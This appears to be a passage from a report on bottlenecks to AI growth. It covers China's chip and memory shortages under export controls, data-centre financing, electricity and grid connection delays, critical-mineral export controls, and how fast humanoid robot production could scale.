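| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These forecasts depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand and on whether the controls last.

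China's earlier purchases suggest that it would have far more chips without the export controls. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new restrictions cut off sales. American chip designers were rapidly increasing their purchases, and by the second half of 2025 they were taking nearly all of the world's HBM supply. The ban therefore shifted scarce memory from China to the United States, which was already ahead in AI.

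But Chinese developers have stayed only about three months behind the best public models, mostly by using compute more efficiently and possibly by distilling American models. The controls also give Huawei a protected market. In 2025, after the United States restricted a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power. Huawei partly makes up for its weak chips by connecting up to 384 of them in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

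Export controls on chips seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A chip shortage could hurt China more once AI agents do much of the work, because the number of agents a country can run depends on its computing capacity.

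Nobody knows how much of the hardware gap the export controls caused. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But their revenue could be low partly because of the chip shortage, since Moonshot AI had to turn away subscribers.

Congress may soon tighten the controls further. McGuire, who favours this, expects it to pass a law by the end of the year that would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another bill would ban exports to China of the best lithography machines it can still buy.

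### Paying before the money comes in

A company that wants more compute in 2028 has to commit money now, before it knows how much its customers will pay. In its filing to go public, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

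Whether this is reckless depends on how fast Anthropic grows. It now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, and at that rate it would take 22 years to spend $895 billion. It would take two and a half years if spending kept growing fourfold a year, or about four years if spending doubled each year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year, but that was down from 144% the quarter before.

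The cloud companies that build the data centres also borrow. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip supplier invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports higher sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the supplier loses its investment and a customer, and lenders to either company may lose money too.

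In Sytsma's model, a leader pays for more hardware with its extra income. Borrowing lets it buy the hardware before that income arrives, but leaves it exposed if investors lose confidence. Google and Meta could keep buying chips with advertising revenue, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to fund their purchases. The existing chips would still be there after a crash, though, and followers might be able to rent them cheaply.

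Fear of a crash also prolongs the chip shortage. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year, less than half its operating profit in the third quarter alone. A factory it starts now might open just as demand falls, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of possible overcapacity. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. Long-term contracts move some of this risk to buyers, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and for ASML's machines, which only very rich companies can afford to do.

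### Whom scarcity slows, shuts out or empowers

Chip scarcity could slow even the leaders. The five developers in the table used about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year, while the world's recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If all five grew as fast as OpenAI and the world's compute kept growing at its recent rate, they would need every AI chip in the world in under three years. Either their growth will slow before then or chip production will have to speed up. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the leaders slowed, followers that could still get enough chips would narrow the capability gap.

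Laws restrict Chinese companies' access to AI chips, and high prices and long-term contracts shut out smaller buyers. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, so a start-up with a better chip design would have trouble getting it made in large numbers. The memory shortage also raises costs for makers of phones, computers and game consoles.

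Among suppliers, TSMC and ASML have the most leverage. Google and Amazon can design their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, and memory buyers can choose among three companies. Samsung could overtake SK Hynix in HBM in 2027, according to *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026). But all the leading American designers need TSMC, and TSMC needs ASML. American export controls therefore rely heavily on Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies.

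Cloud companies have leverage over the developers that rent from them. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Google and some from SpaceX, both of which compete with it. Google has an incentive to keep a customer that pays billions, but it could favour its own models if chips became scarcer.

A war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips to the leading American AI developers and most of their followers. China's domestic chip industry wouldn't necessarily protect its economy, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy.

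## Electricity for data centres

Developers sometimes wait longer for electricity than for chips. The world has plenty of energy, and data centres use only a small share of it, but it is hard to deliver a lot of it to one place within a year or two.

### How much data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used estimates. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and about 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be around 3% of the world's total. Use by AI-focused data centres would triple to 465 TWh by 2030, according to the trade publication Enlit, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. Use by all other data centres would grow from about 330 to 485 TWh. Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. For example, Our World in Data's *How much energy do data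 centers and artificial intelligence use* gives 788 TWh for 2025, including cryptocurrency mining.

The United States, Europe and China together use about 85% of data centre electricity, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). American data centres used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and a government estimate for 2028 ranges from 325 to 580 TWh, Orrerie reports. The research institute of China's largest grid company expected the country's data centre use to reach 400 TWh by 2030, twice the 2020 level, according to *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's peak demand (IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*). Many of them will probably never be built.

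The IEA forecasts that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple in five years. The forecast assumes a sharp slowdown, because tripling takes growth of only 25% a year and use grew 50% in 2025. The IEA explains in *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) that shortages of power equipment and chips are holding back construction. Demand isn't weakening. The energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold each year, but people increasingly use agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple chatbot.

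Forecasts that extend the current trend are much higher. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by 2030. If they drew that much all year, they would use 876 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use.

### Why a site can wait years for power

Before connecting a large customer or a power plant, a grid operator has to work out how the connection would change power flows across the network and which equipment would need upgrading. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) attributes the slowness of this process in the United States to speculative requests. Operators handle requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them, so developers ask for connections in several places, often before they have any customers. By October 2025, data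 centres had requested 143.5 GW from the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 GW. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build.

A site with an approved connection still needs equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes utilities that promise a data centre 500 megawatts for 2027, then postpone it to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. New power plants need turbines, which are just as scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). *The IEA Weighs in* notes that manufacturers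 plan only modest expansions, mostly in existing factories.

Developers that generate their own power need permits to pollute the air. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, chose a site near a state border to improve its chances of getting one. Tennessee couldn't approve a gigawatt-scale gas plant in time, so the company built it in Mississippi.

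The table compares these waits with the time it takes to build a data centre. The figure for Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, comes from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data centre | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | CSIS |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months (median in 2023), up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
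| Transformers | 2–4 years | *The IEA Weighs in*; Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Large gas turbines | 3–5 years | *The IEA Weighs in*; Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Efficient large gas plant, from planning to operation | 4–6 years | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Major transmission lines | Few before the 2030s | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Small turbines and engines for on-site power | 1–3 years | Pandey and colleagues |
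| Air permit for on-site power | A year or more | Pandey and colleagues |
| The data centre itself | 4 months for a 140 MW site at the fastest; perhaps 2 years for a large campus | Ostrovsky for the fastest |

Some of these waits overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. But almost any of them can last longer than it takes to build the data centre.

More power plants don't help much if they can't run when demand is highest. Solar panels produce nothing after sunset, and most batteries can supply power for only a few hours. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States adds only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak demand. They expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027.

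### What a year's delay costs

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh, nearly 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Less than half of the power supplied to a 1 GW data centre reaches the AI chips. On a hot day in Texas, cooling and other overheads can take about 300 MW, which leaves 700 MW for the computing equipment. AI chips account for about 40% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so they get around 400 MW. The rest of the servers and the network use the remaining 300 MW. The chips' 400 MW is enough for about 570,000 of Nvidia's H100s at 700 watts each.

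To avoid waiting for the grid, a developer could build its own gas plant. A 1 GW site would need more than 1 GW of generators, because some will always be broken or under repair. For a 200 MW site, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines: seven to run, one to cover a failure, and one to cover maintenance. The IEA estimates that 30% to 70% extra capacity is needed, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, that costs $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year.

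On-site power also costs more to produce. If it costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the developer pays an extra $440 million a year. Even at the higher construction cost, the plant and 15 years of this premium would together cost about $10 billion, roughly the revenue the developer would lose by waiting one year.

This comparison somewhat overstates the case for on-site power because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. A developer that waits saves on operating costs, and if it hasn't bought its chips yet, it can buy better ones later. But even if only half the lost revenue would have been profit, a year's delay would still cost more than the plant. A leading developer could also lose its lead during the delay, since followers are only months behind.

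### Can developers pay their way round the shortage?

CSIS calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Anthropic warned in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such rapid growth. Researchers at Epoch AI once held a similar view, predicting in their 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that power would be the first limit on larger training runs, followed by chip manufacturing.

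By December 2025, other Epoch AI researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that electricity costs little compared with chips. OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. The gas plant in the example would add at most about 10% to that.

One company can get around a shortage by outbidding another for a turbine, but that doesn't increase the total supply. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly manufacturers can expand. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, so large increases are possible, but orders collapsed soon afterwards. GE Vernova now plans to reach only 24 GW a year. The four Western companies that make most of the blades could lose even more than their customers if AI spending collapsed.

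So far, developers have found substitutes for large turbines, which are in short supply. Wärtsilä sells them engines of the kind that power cruise ships, and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, sells them smaller turbines. By the end of 2025, twelve suppliers had each sold more than 400 MW of on-site gas generation to American data centres. Ontiveros and colleagues say these newer suppliers made the shortage "far easier" to overcome than many had feared.

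Forecasts of on-site power generation at data centres vary enormously. Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, with yearly equipment sales passing 50 GW by 2029. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres worldwide by 2030, and doubts that on-site generation is a faster route at scale. It found that about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA's caution seems reasonable for projects that are mostly still plans, but its forecast would be far too low if even a large minority of them went ahead.

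Data centres could also get more power from the existing grid. The grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours, the American grid could supply another 76 GW. Regulators have started to allow such arrangements. Under rules that took effect in Texas in July, a data centre can connect at the full size it requested before new transmission lines are ready, if it lets the grid operator cut its power use whenever the existing lines are overloaded. In June, federal regulators also approved a faster study process, which takes about ten months, for some new power plants on the largest American grid.

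The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Epoch AI's newer view, at least for rich developers. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers still want more chips than they can get, which suggests they expect to be able to power them. But power shortages have clearly delayed individual sites and raised costs, and the shortages may get worse after 2027 if the grid's spare capacity runs out.

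Public opposition could slow the construction of data centres. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. If households think AI is raising their bills, local governments may refuse permits however much developers offer.

Smaller developers have fewer ways round the shortage. Utilities increasingly require customers to put down large deposits or promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. One data centre company arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such promises. The shortage also gives some suppliers leverage. China, for instance, restricts exports of yttrium, a metal used in turbine blades.

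### Chinese power and American chips

In 2025 China added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. These totals aren't directly comparable, because wind and solar plants rarely run at full capacity and storage doesn't generate electricity. But even if China's new plants average only 15% of their capacity, they will produce about 570 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Much of that will go to factories, cars and homes, and some will be generated when or where it isn't needed.

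Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs, said people there treated energy for AI as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). A tour of successful hubs is weak evidence about the whole country, but Ma's report fits the figures on new capacity.

China can use its extra power to make up for inefficient chips. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, so a chip that is three years behind needs about 2.7 times (1.4³) as much electricity for the same work. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026. To match their computing capacity with chips three years behind, China would need about 58 GW, slightly less than the average output of the wind and solar plants it added in 2025.

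More power can't make up for China's shortage of chips. To match the computing power of Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have to make about 26 times as many chips as Epoch AI expects it to make this year. Suppose the United States has enough chips to use 40 GW but only 30 GW of power, while China has 100 GW of power but only enough chips to use 4 GW. The United States would run 30 GW of AI and China would run 4 GW, even if China added another 100 GW of power.

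The United States can probably end its power shortage sooner than China can end its chip shortage. It can add gas plants within about five years, and its companies can install chips in other countries that have spare power. China can't easily end its shortage while export controls keep it from buying the machines and memory it needs.

China's electricity supply would become a much larger advantage if its chip industry caught up. China could then power new chips as fast as it made them, while American companies might still be waiting for transformers and grid connections. This is one way China could gain the infrastructure-based lead that Sytsma considers possible, even if its best models remained slightly behind.

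## Minerals and who processes them

China's restrictions on yttrium are part of a wider system of controls on minerals used in chips, optical cables and robot motors. A mineral can be scarce because there is too little ore, because companies can't open mines quickly enough, or because one country does most of the refining. A lack of ore or mines raises the price for everyone, while a country that dominates refining can choose which buyers to supply.

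### Plenty of ore, few refineries

The 17 rare earth elements are fairly common, despite their name. Four of them (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) go into strong permanent magnets, which allow small motors to be powerful. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts the world's reserves of all rare earths (known deposits that companies can profitably mine) at more than 85 million tonnes. These reserves would last over 200 years at the 2025 rate of mining.

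Processing is the hard part of producing rare earths, because they occur together and are so alike chemically that refineries need many stages of solvent extraction to separate them. Other factories turn the separated oxides into metals and alloys, then press and heat alloy powder to make "sintered" magnets, the high-performance kind.

The table gives China's share of each step. The rare earth figures are for 2024 and come from the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. The others are for 2025 and come from three more US Geological Survey summaries: *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026).

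| Mineral | Main uses | China's share of mining | China's share of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet rare earths | Motors in robots and electric cars, wind turbines | 60% | 91% of refining, 94% of sintered magnets |
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers, radar | By-product of aluminium ore | 99% of primary production |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, some chips | By-product of zinc ore and coal | Largest producer, but nobody has reliable world totals |
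| Copper | Power grids, motors, data centres | 8% | 48% of refining |

Gallium is produced only as a byproduct of other metals. Aluminium ore contains about 50 grams per tonne, and aluminium producers can recover some of it if they install the right equipment. World resources of this ore contain over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand times yearly production, although producers could never recover all of it. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987.

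Copper has the opposite problem, with too few mines to supply its refineries. Reserves equal about 43 years of mining, but a new mine takes around 17 years from discovery to production. *Acid test* (2026), on the trade site Mining.com, reports an IEA projection that supply will fall about 25% short of requirements in 2035. Smelters have so much spare capacity that the benchmark fee miners pay them fell to zero this year. China would gain little by withholding refined copper, because smelters elsewhere are running below 70% of capacity and China itself depends on foreign ore.

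### China's export controls since 2023

China has restricted gallium, germanium and rare earths in steps, and suspended some of the restrictions during trade talks with the United States.

| Introduced | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | Not covered by the formal suspensions |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
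| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths or technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's current suspensions of its new rare earth controls and its export control on strategic metals were due to end in November 2026, after a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report that China extended each by only two months. The April 2025 licensing still applies, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

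Suspending the gallium ban did little to restore deliveries. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) reports that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April, more than triple its level at the start of 2025, while the Chinese price stayed steady. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide for chips, said it had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest possible reasons, including a backlog of applications, worries about military use, and China's wish to keep bargaining power.

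China's germanium exports similarly fell from about 36,700 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,500 in the same months of 2025. Tolcin puts the average European price at $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 and $4,100 in 2025.

The rare earth controls did more visible damage, but for a shorter time. China's exports of the restricted elements and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily closed production lines. China then granted licences, and exports recovered.

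The October 2025 rule went much further. From December 2025, it would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for goods made outside China, much as American rules cover chips made abroad with American technology.

American gallium users coped well with China's export ban. According to Schnebele's figures, they used about 19,000 kilograms in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Suppliers in countries such as Germany and Japan sent more gallium, mostly recycled from chip-making scrap, and some Chinese exporters evaded the ban by mislabelling gallium. In *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) conclude that the controls failed to give China sustained leverage over the United States.

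That conclusion fits the consumption figures for 2025, but it may not hold much longer. The scrap comes largely from Chinese gallium, and Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, says a shortage of scrap is limiting its growth. Consumption can also stay steady even when manufacturers have to turn down orders.

After the April controls, many manufacturers began replacing the restricted elements in magnets with holmium, another rare earth. China added holmium to its controls in October.

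### Magnets for ten million robots

Suppose factories started making ten million humanoid robots a year. A humanoid has many small motors in its joints. If together they need as much magnet as the main motor of an electric car, which the IEA puts at 2 to 4 kilograms, then

10 million × 2 to 4 kg = 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of magnets.

Rare earths make up about 30% of such a magnet's weight, so the robots would need 6,000 to 12,000 tonnes of them. The world used roughly 90,000 tonnes of the four magnet elements in 2024, so the robots would add 7% to 13% to that year's demand. The IEA already expects demand to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, so an increase of this size looks manageable for the world as a whole.

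Getting enough magnets for the robots would be much harder without China, which exported 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025. The robots would need 35% to 70% of that amount, in competition with carmakers and other buyers. Companies outside China plan to produce magnets and alloys containing only about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035, and the robots would need one-third to two-thirds of that.

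Building a hundred million robots a year would require 60,000 to 120,000 tonnes of rare earths, about as much as the whole world uses now. Even China would need many more mines and refineries, unless engineers designed motors that used less magnet material.

### Whether a 1% input can hold back growth

Binder argues that minerals can't slow an automated economy much, because mining is only about 1% of output. If mining became three times as expensive and everything else stayed the same, total costs would rise by 2%. The effect on a single product can be even smaller. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car.

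This reasoning works if buyers can get the material by paying more, but not if it is unavailable at any price and they have nothing to use instead. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that an input's share of costs is a good guide to the effect of small disruptions, but that large disruptions can do far more damage than this share suggests when other inputs are poor substitutes.

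The formula used earlier for research labour and compute can illustrate this. Here a mineral has a weight of 1%, everything else has a weight of 99%, and σ again measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much output falls when the supply of the mineral falls.

| Elasticity σ | Supply falls by half | Supply falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 8.3% |
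| 0.1 | 18% | 83% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 50% | 90% |

No single mineral could do this much damage to a real economy, since a magnet shortage stops car factories but not businesses that don't need magnets. But the bottom rows are realistic over a few months for products that contain magnets. A carmaker that has designed a car around one motor can't quickly switch to another, however little the magnet costs. Copper producers faced a similar problem this year with sulphuric acid, which they use to extract over 15% of the world's primary copper. War closed the main shipping route for sulphur, China banned acid exports from May, and some producers reportedly had stocks for only 30 to 60 days.

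The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 controls, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the value of the rare earth market. The likely loss is far smaller, because the estimate counts the full value of the affected products, and firms would use up stocks, obtain some licences and redesign what they could.

Binder's argument is stronger over decades. Engineers can replace copper with aluminium in power cables or design motors that need less dysprosium, and high prices pay for new mines and refineries. In the table's terms, σ rises over time and supply recovers.

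Binder's automated economy doubles every year or so, which leaves little time to adjust. If copper mining doubled every year from its present 23 million tonnes, it would exhaust today's reserves of 980 million tonnes in the sixth year. All the copper that geologists have identified or expect to find, about 5 billion tonnes, would last only until the eighth year. By then, yearly use would be 128 times today's, which supports Binder's claim that there are enough minerals for a far larger economy. (Binder expects only oil to run truly short, and thinks that replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.) But companies would have to open mines in months instead of 17 years. Robots could dig faster, but they couldn't settle the kind of legal dispute that is holding up the Resolution copper project in the United States.

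### What happened after 2010

China had already restricted rare earth exports in 2010, using quotas and licences, and some prices temporarily rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization eventually ruled against the controls, and China removed them. Japan, a major buyer, worked with its manufacturers to use less, and its total demand for rare earths fell to 30% below the 2010 level.

Some of that fall may reflect Japan losing magnet production to China. Japan made nearly half the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and about 5% in 2024, while China's share rose from around 50% to 94%. China's power over prices faded within a few years, but buyers became more dependent on its factories.

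In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tonnes of rare earths but produced only 95 tonnes of separated compounds and metals, according to Johnston. It exported most of the rest for processing abroad. By 2025 it was producing 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals, and its exports of ores and compounds had fallen by more than two-thirds.

### How soon other suppliers could replace China

New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced China's share of rare earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) forecasts a fall to 70% by 2035 if companies finish their planned projects on time. Magnet production will shift more slowly, as planned output outside China in 2035 is only about a third of planned mining outside China.

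Equipment and know-how are probably bigger obstacles to processing minerals outside China than money. The IEA puts the cost of meeting the rest of the world's demand without China at about $60 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending commitments. But few companies outside China make the processing equipment, and deliveries can take several years. China also banned exports of its rare earth refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so engineers elsewhere have to work out some of the methods themselves. The same kind of tacit knowledge made stealth fighters hard to copy.

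Chinese gallium should be easier to replace, since so little is used. Idle plants in countries such as Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea could produce an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, over five times American consumption. Hart and Funaiole blame Chinese industrial policy for driving competitors out of the market, and don't expect the new American-backed projects to reach full capacity before mid-2027. Anyone who restarts a plant also risks losing money if China resumes exports and the price collapses, so investors may want governments to guarantee a minimum price.

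Recycling will help mainly in the long run. It could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050, but most of today's scrap comes from magnet factories in China, and the magnets in most electric cars and wind turbines are still in use. A stockpile would help sooner. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their magnet material imports from China at a net operating cost of about $200 million. They would have to buy before a shortage began, because large purchases during one would push prices up further.

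## How fast robots could multiply

In the earlier magnet example, factories made ten million humanoid robots a year, about 200 times as many as they will probably make in 2026. Production could grow that much fairly quickly if robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations those robots need, without human labour. Such rapid growth in physical production is called an industrial explosion. Two published estimates suggest that an economy growing this way could double in about a year. The world's stock of industrial robots last took six or seven years to double.

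### Robots at work today

The typical factory robot is an arm that repeats a programmed motion, such as welding the same seam on every car. Factories had 5 million of these industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, which implies that roughly 190,000 old robots went out of use. China installed 354,000 of the new ones, or 59%, followed by the United States with about 38,500 and Japan with about 36,000.

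Industrial robots are not very expensive. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $30,000 per robot. Programming and installation cost extra.

Humanoid robots, which have human-like bodies so they can work in places designed for people, are much rarer. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, and Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the year. The table combines Counterpoint's first-half figures with third-quarter figures from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). All six companies in the table are Chinese.

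| Maker | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 29% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26% |
| UBTech | 4% | 20% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5% |
| Booster Robotics | Outside the top five | 5% |
| Leju | 3% | Outside the top five |

These counts are rough, and estimates for the first half of the year differ by more than a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 humanoids worldwide. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who puts shipments from China alone at over 40,000. Estimates of China's share also vary, from more than 97% in the first article to 77.9% from the market research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments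 in H1* (2026). But China clearly leads. Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, the best-known American makers, each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*.

Unitree's cheapest humanoid costs $4,900, its popular child-sized G1 costs $13,500, and its larger H2 costs $29,900. Factory robots seem to cost more. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in about 640,000 yuan (over $90,000) for each, including services.

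### What they do reliably

More than 60% of new humanoids are used for entertainment, research and producing training data. Manufacturing accounts for 13% and warehouses for 5%, so factories and warehouses received only about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. Factories install around 300,000 industrial robots in six months.

Humanoids working in factories mostly repeat one task at one station. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot from the Chinese company Aitu that separates pieces of fabric before sewing. Aitu says the robot succeeds 97% of the time with one type of fabric and would pay for itself in about 18 months. Another company says its robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, the same model cut the time for one job from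 about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. These are the makers' own figures, probably from jobs that suit their robots well.

A 97% success rate is good enough for one step if a person is nearby to fix the failures, but not for a long job. A robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 54% of the time (0.97^20). Aitu's general manager says its robots still can't run an entire production flow without people.

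Homes are harder for robots because every home is different. In September 2026 Figure AI tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials. Few people would pay for a household robot with that completion rate.

The International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect mass adoption of humanoids in homes or as general factory helpers in the near or medium term. The federation's members include makers of conventional robots, which may bias its forecast, but humanoids' current performance supports it. The forecast could prove wrong if AI improved at controlling robots as quickly as it has at writing software.

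### Copying a skill and building a body

Chatbots learned largely from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass or how to pull a sheet over a mattress. Robot developers have to record this data themselves, for example by having people steer robots by remote control. Some of Leju's robots work in centres that exist to produce it. Figure AI's robots completed 56% of household trials when their model was trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour, and 9% when it was trained without it.

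Once a developer has trained a robot to do a task, it can send the software to every robot of the same design overnight. A rival could steal the software, but its robots may have different hands and joints and need further training. Skills may therefore spread among robots almost as fast as other software, but the number of robots can't grow that fast.

Using AI to do the work of a million office clerks would take enough chips to run many copies of one program. A company that wanted robots to do the work of a million warehouse workers would need about 333,000 of them if each could cover three shifts. That is more than six times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects the whole world to make in 2026. If the robots lasted five years, the company would have to replace about 67,000 of them every year to keep its fleet the same size.

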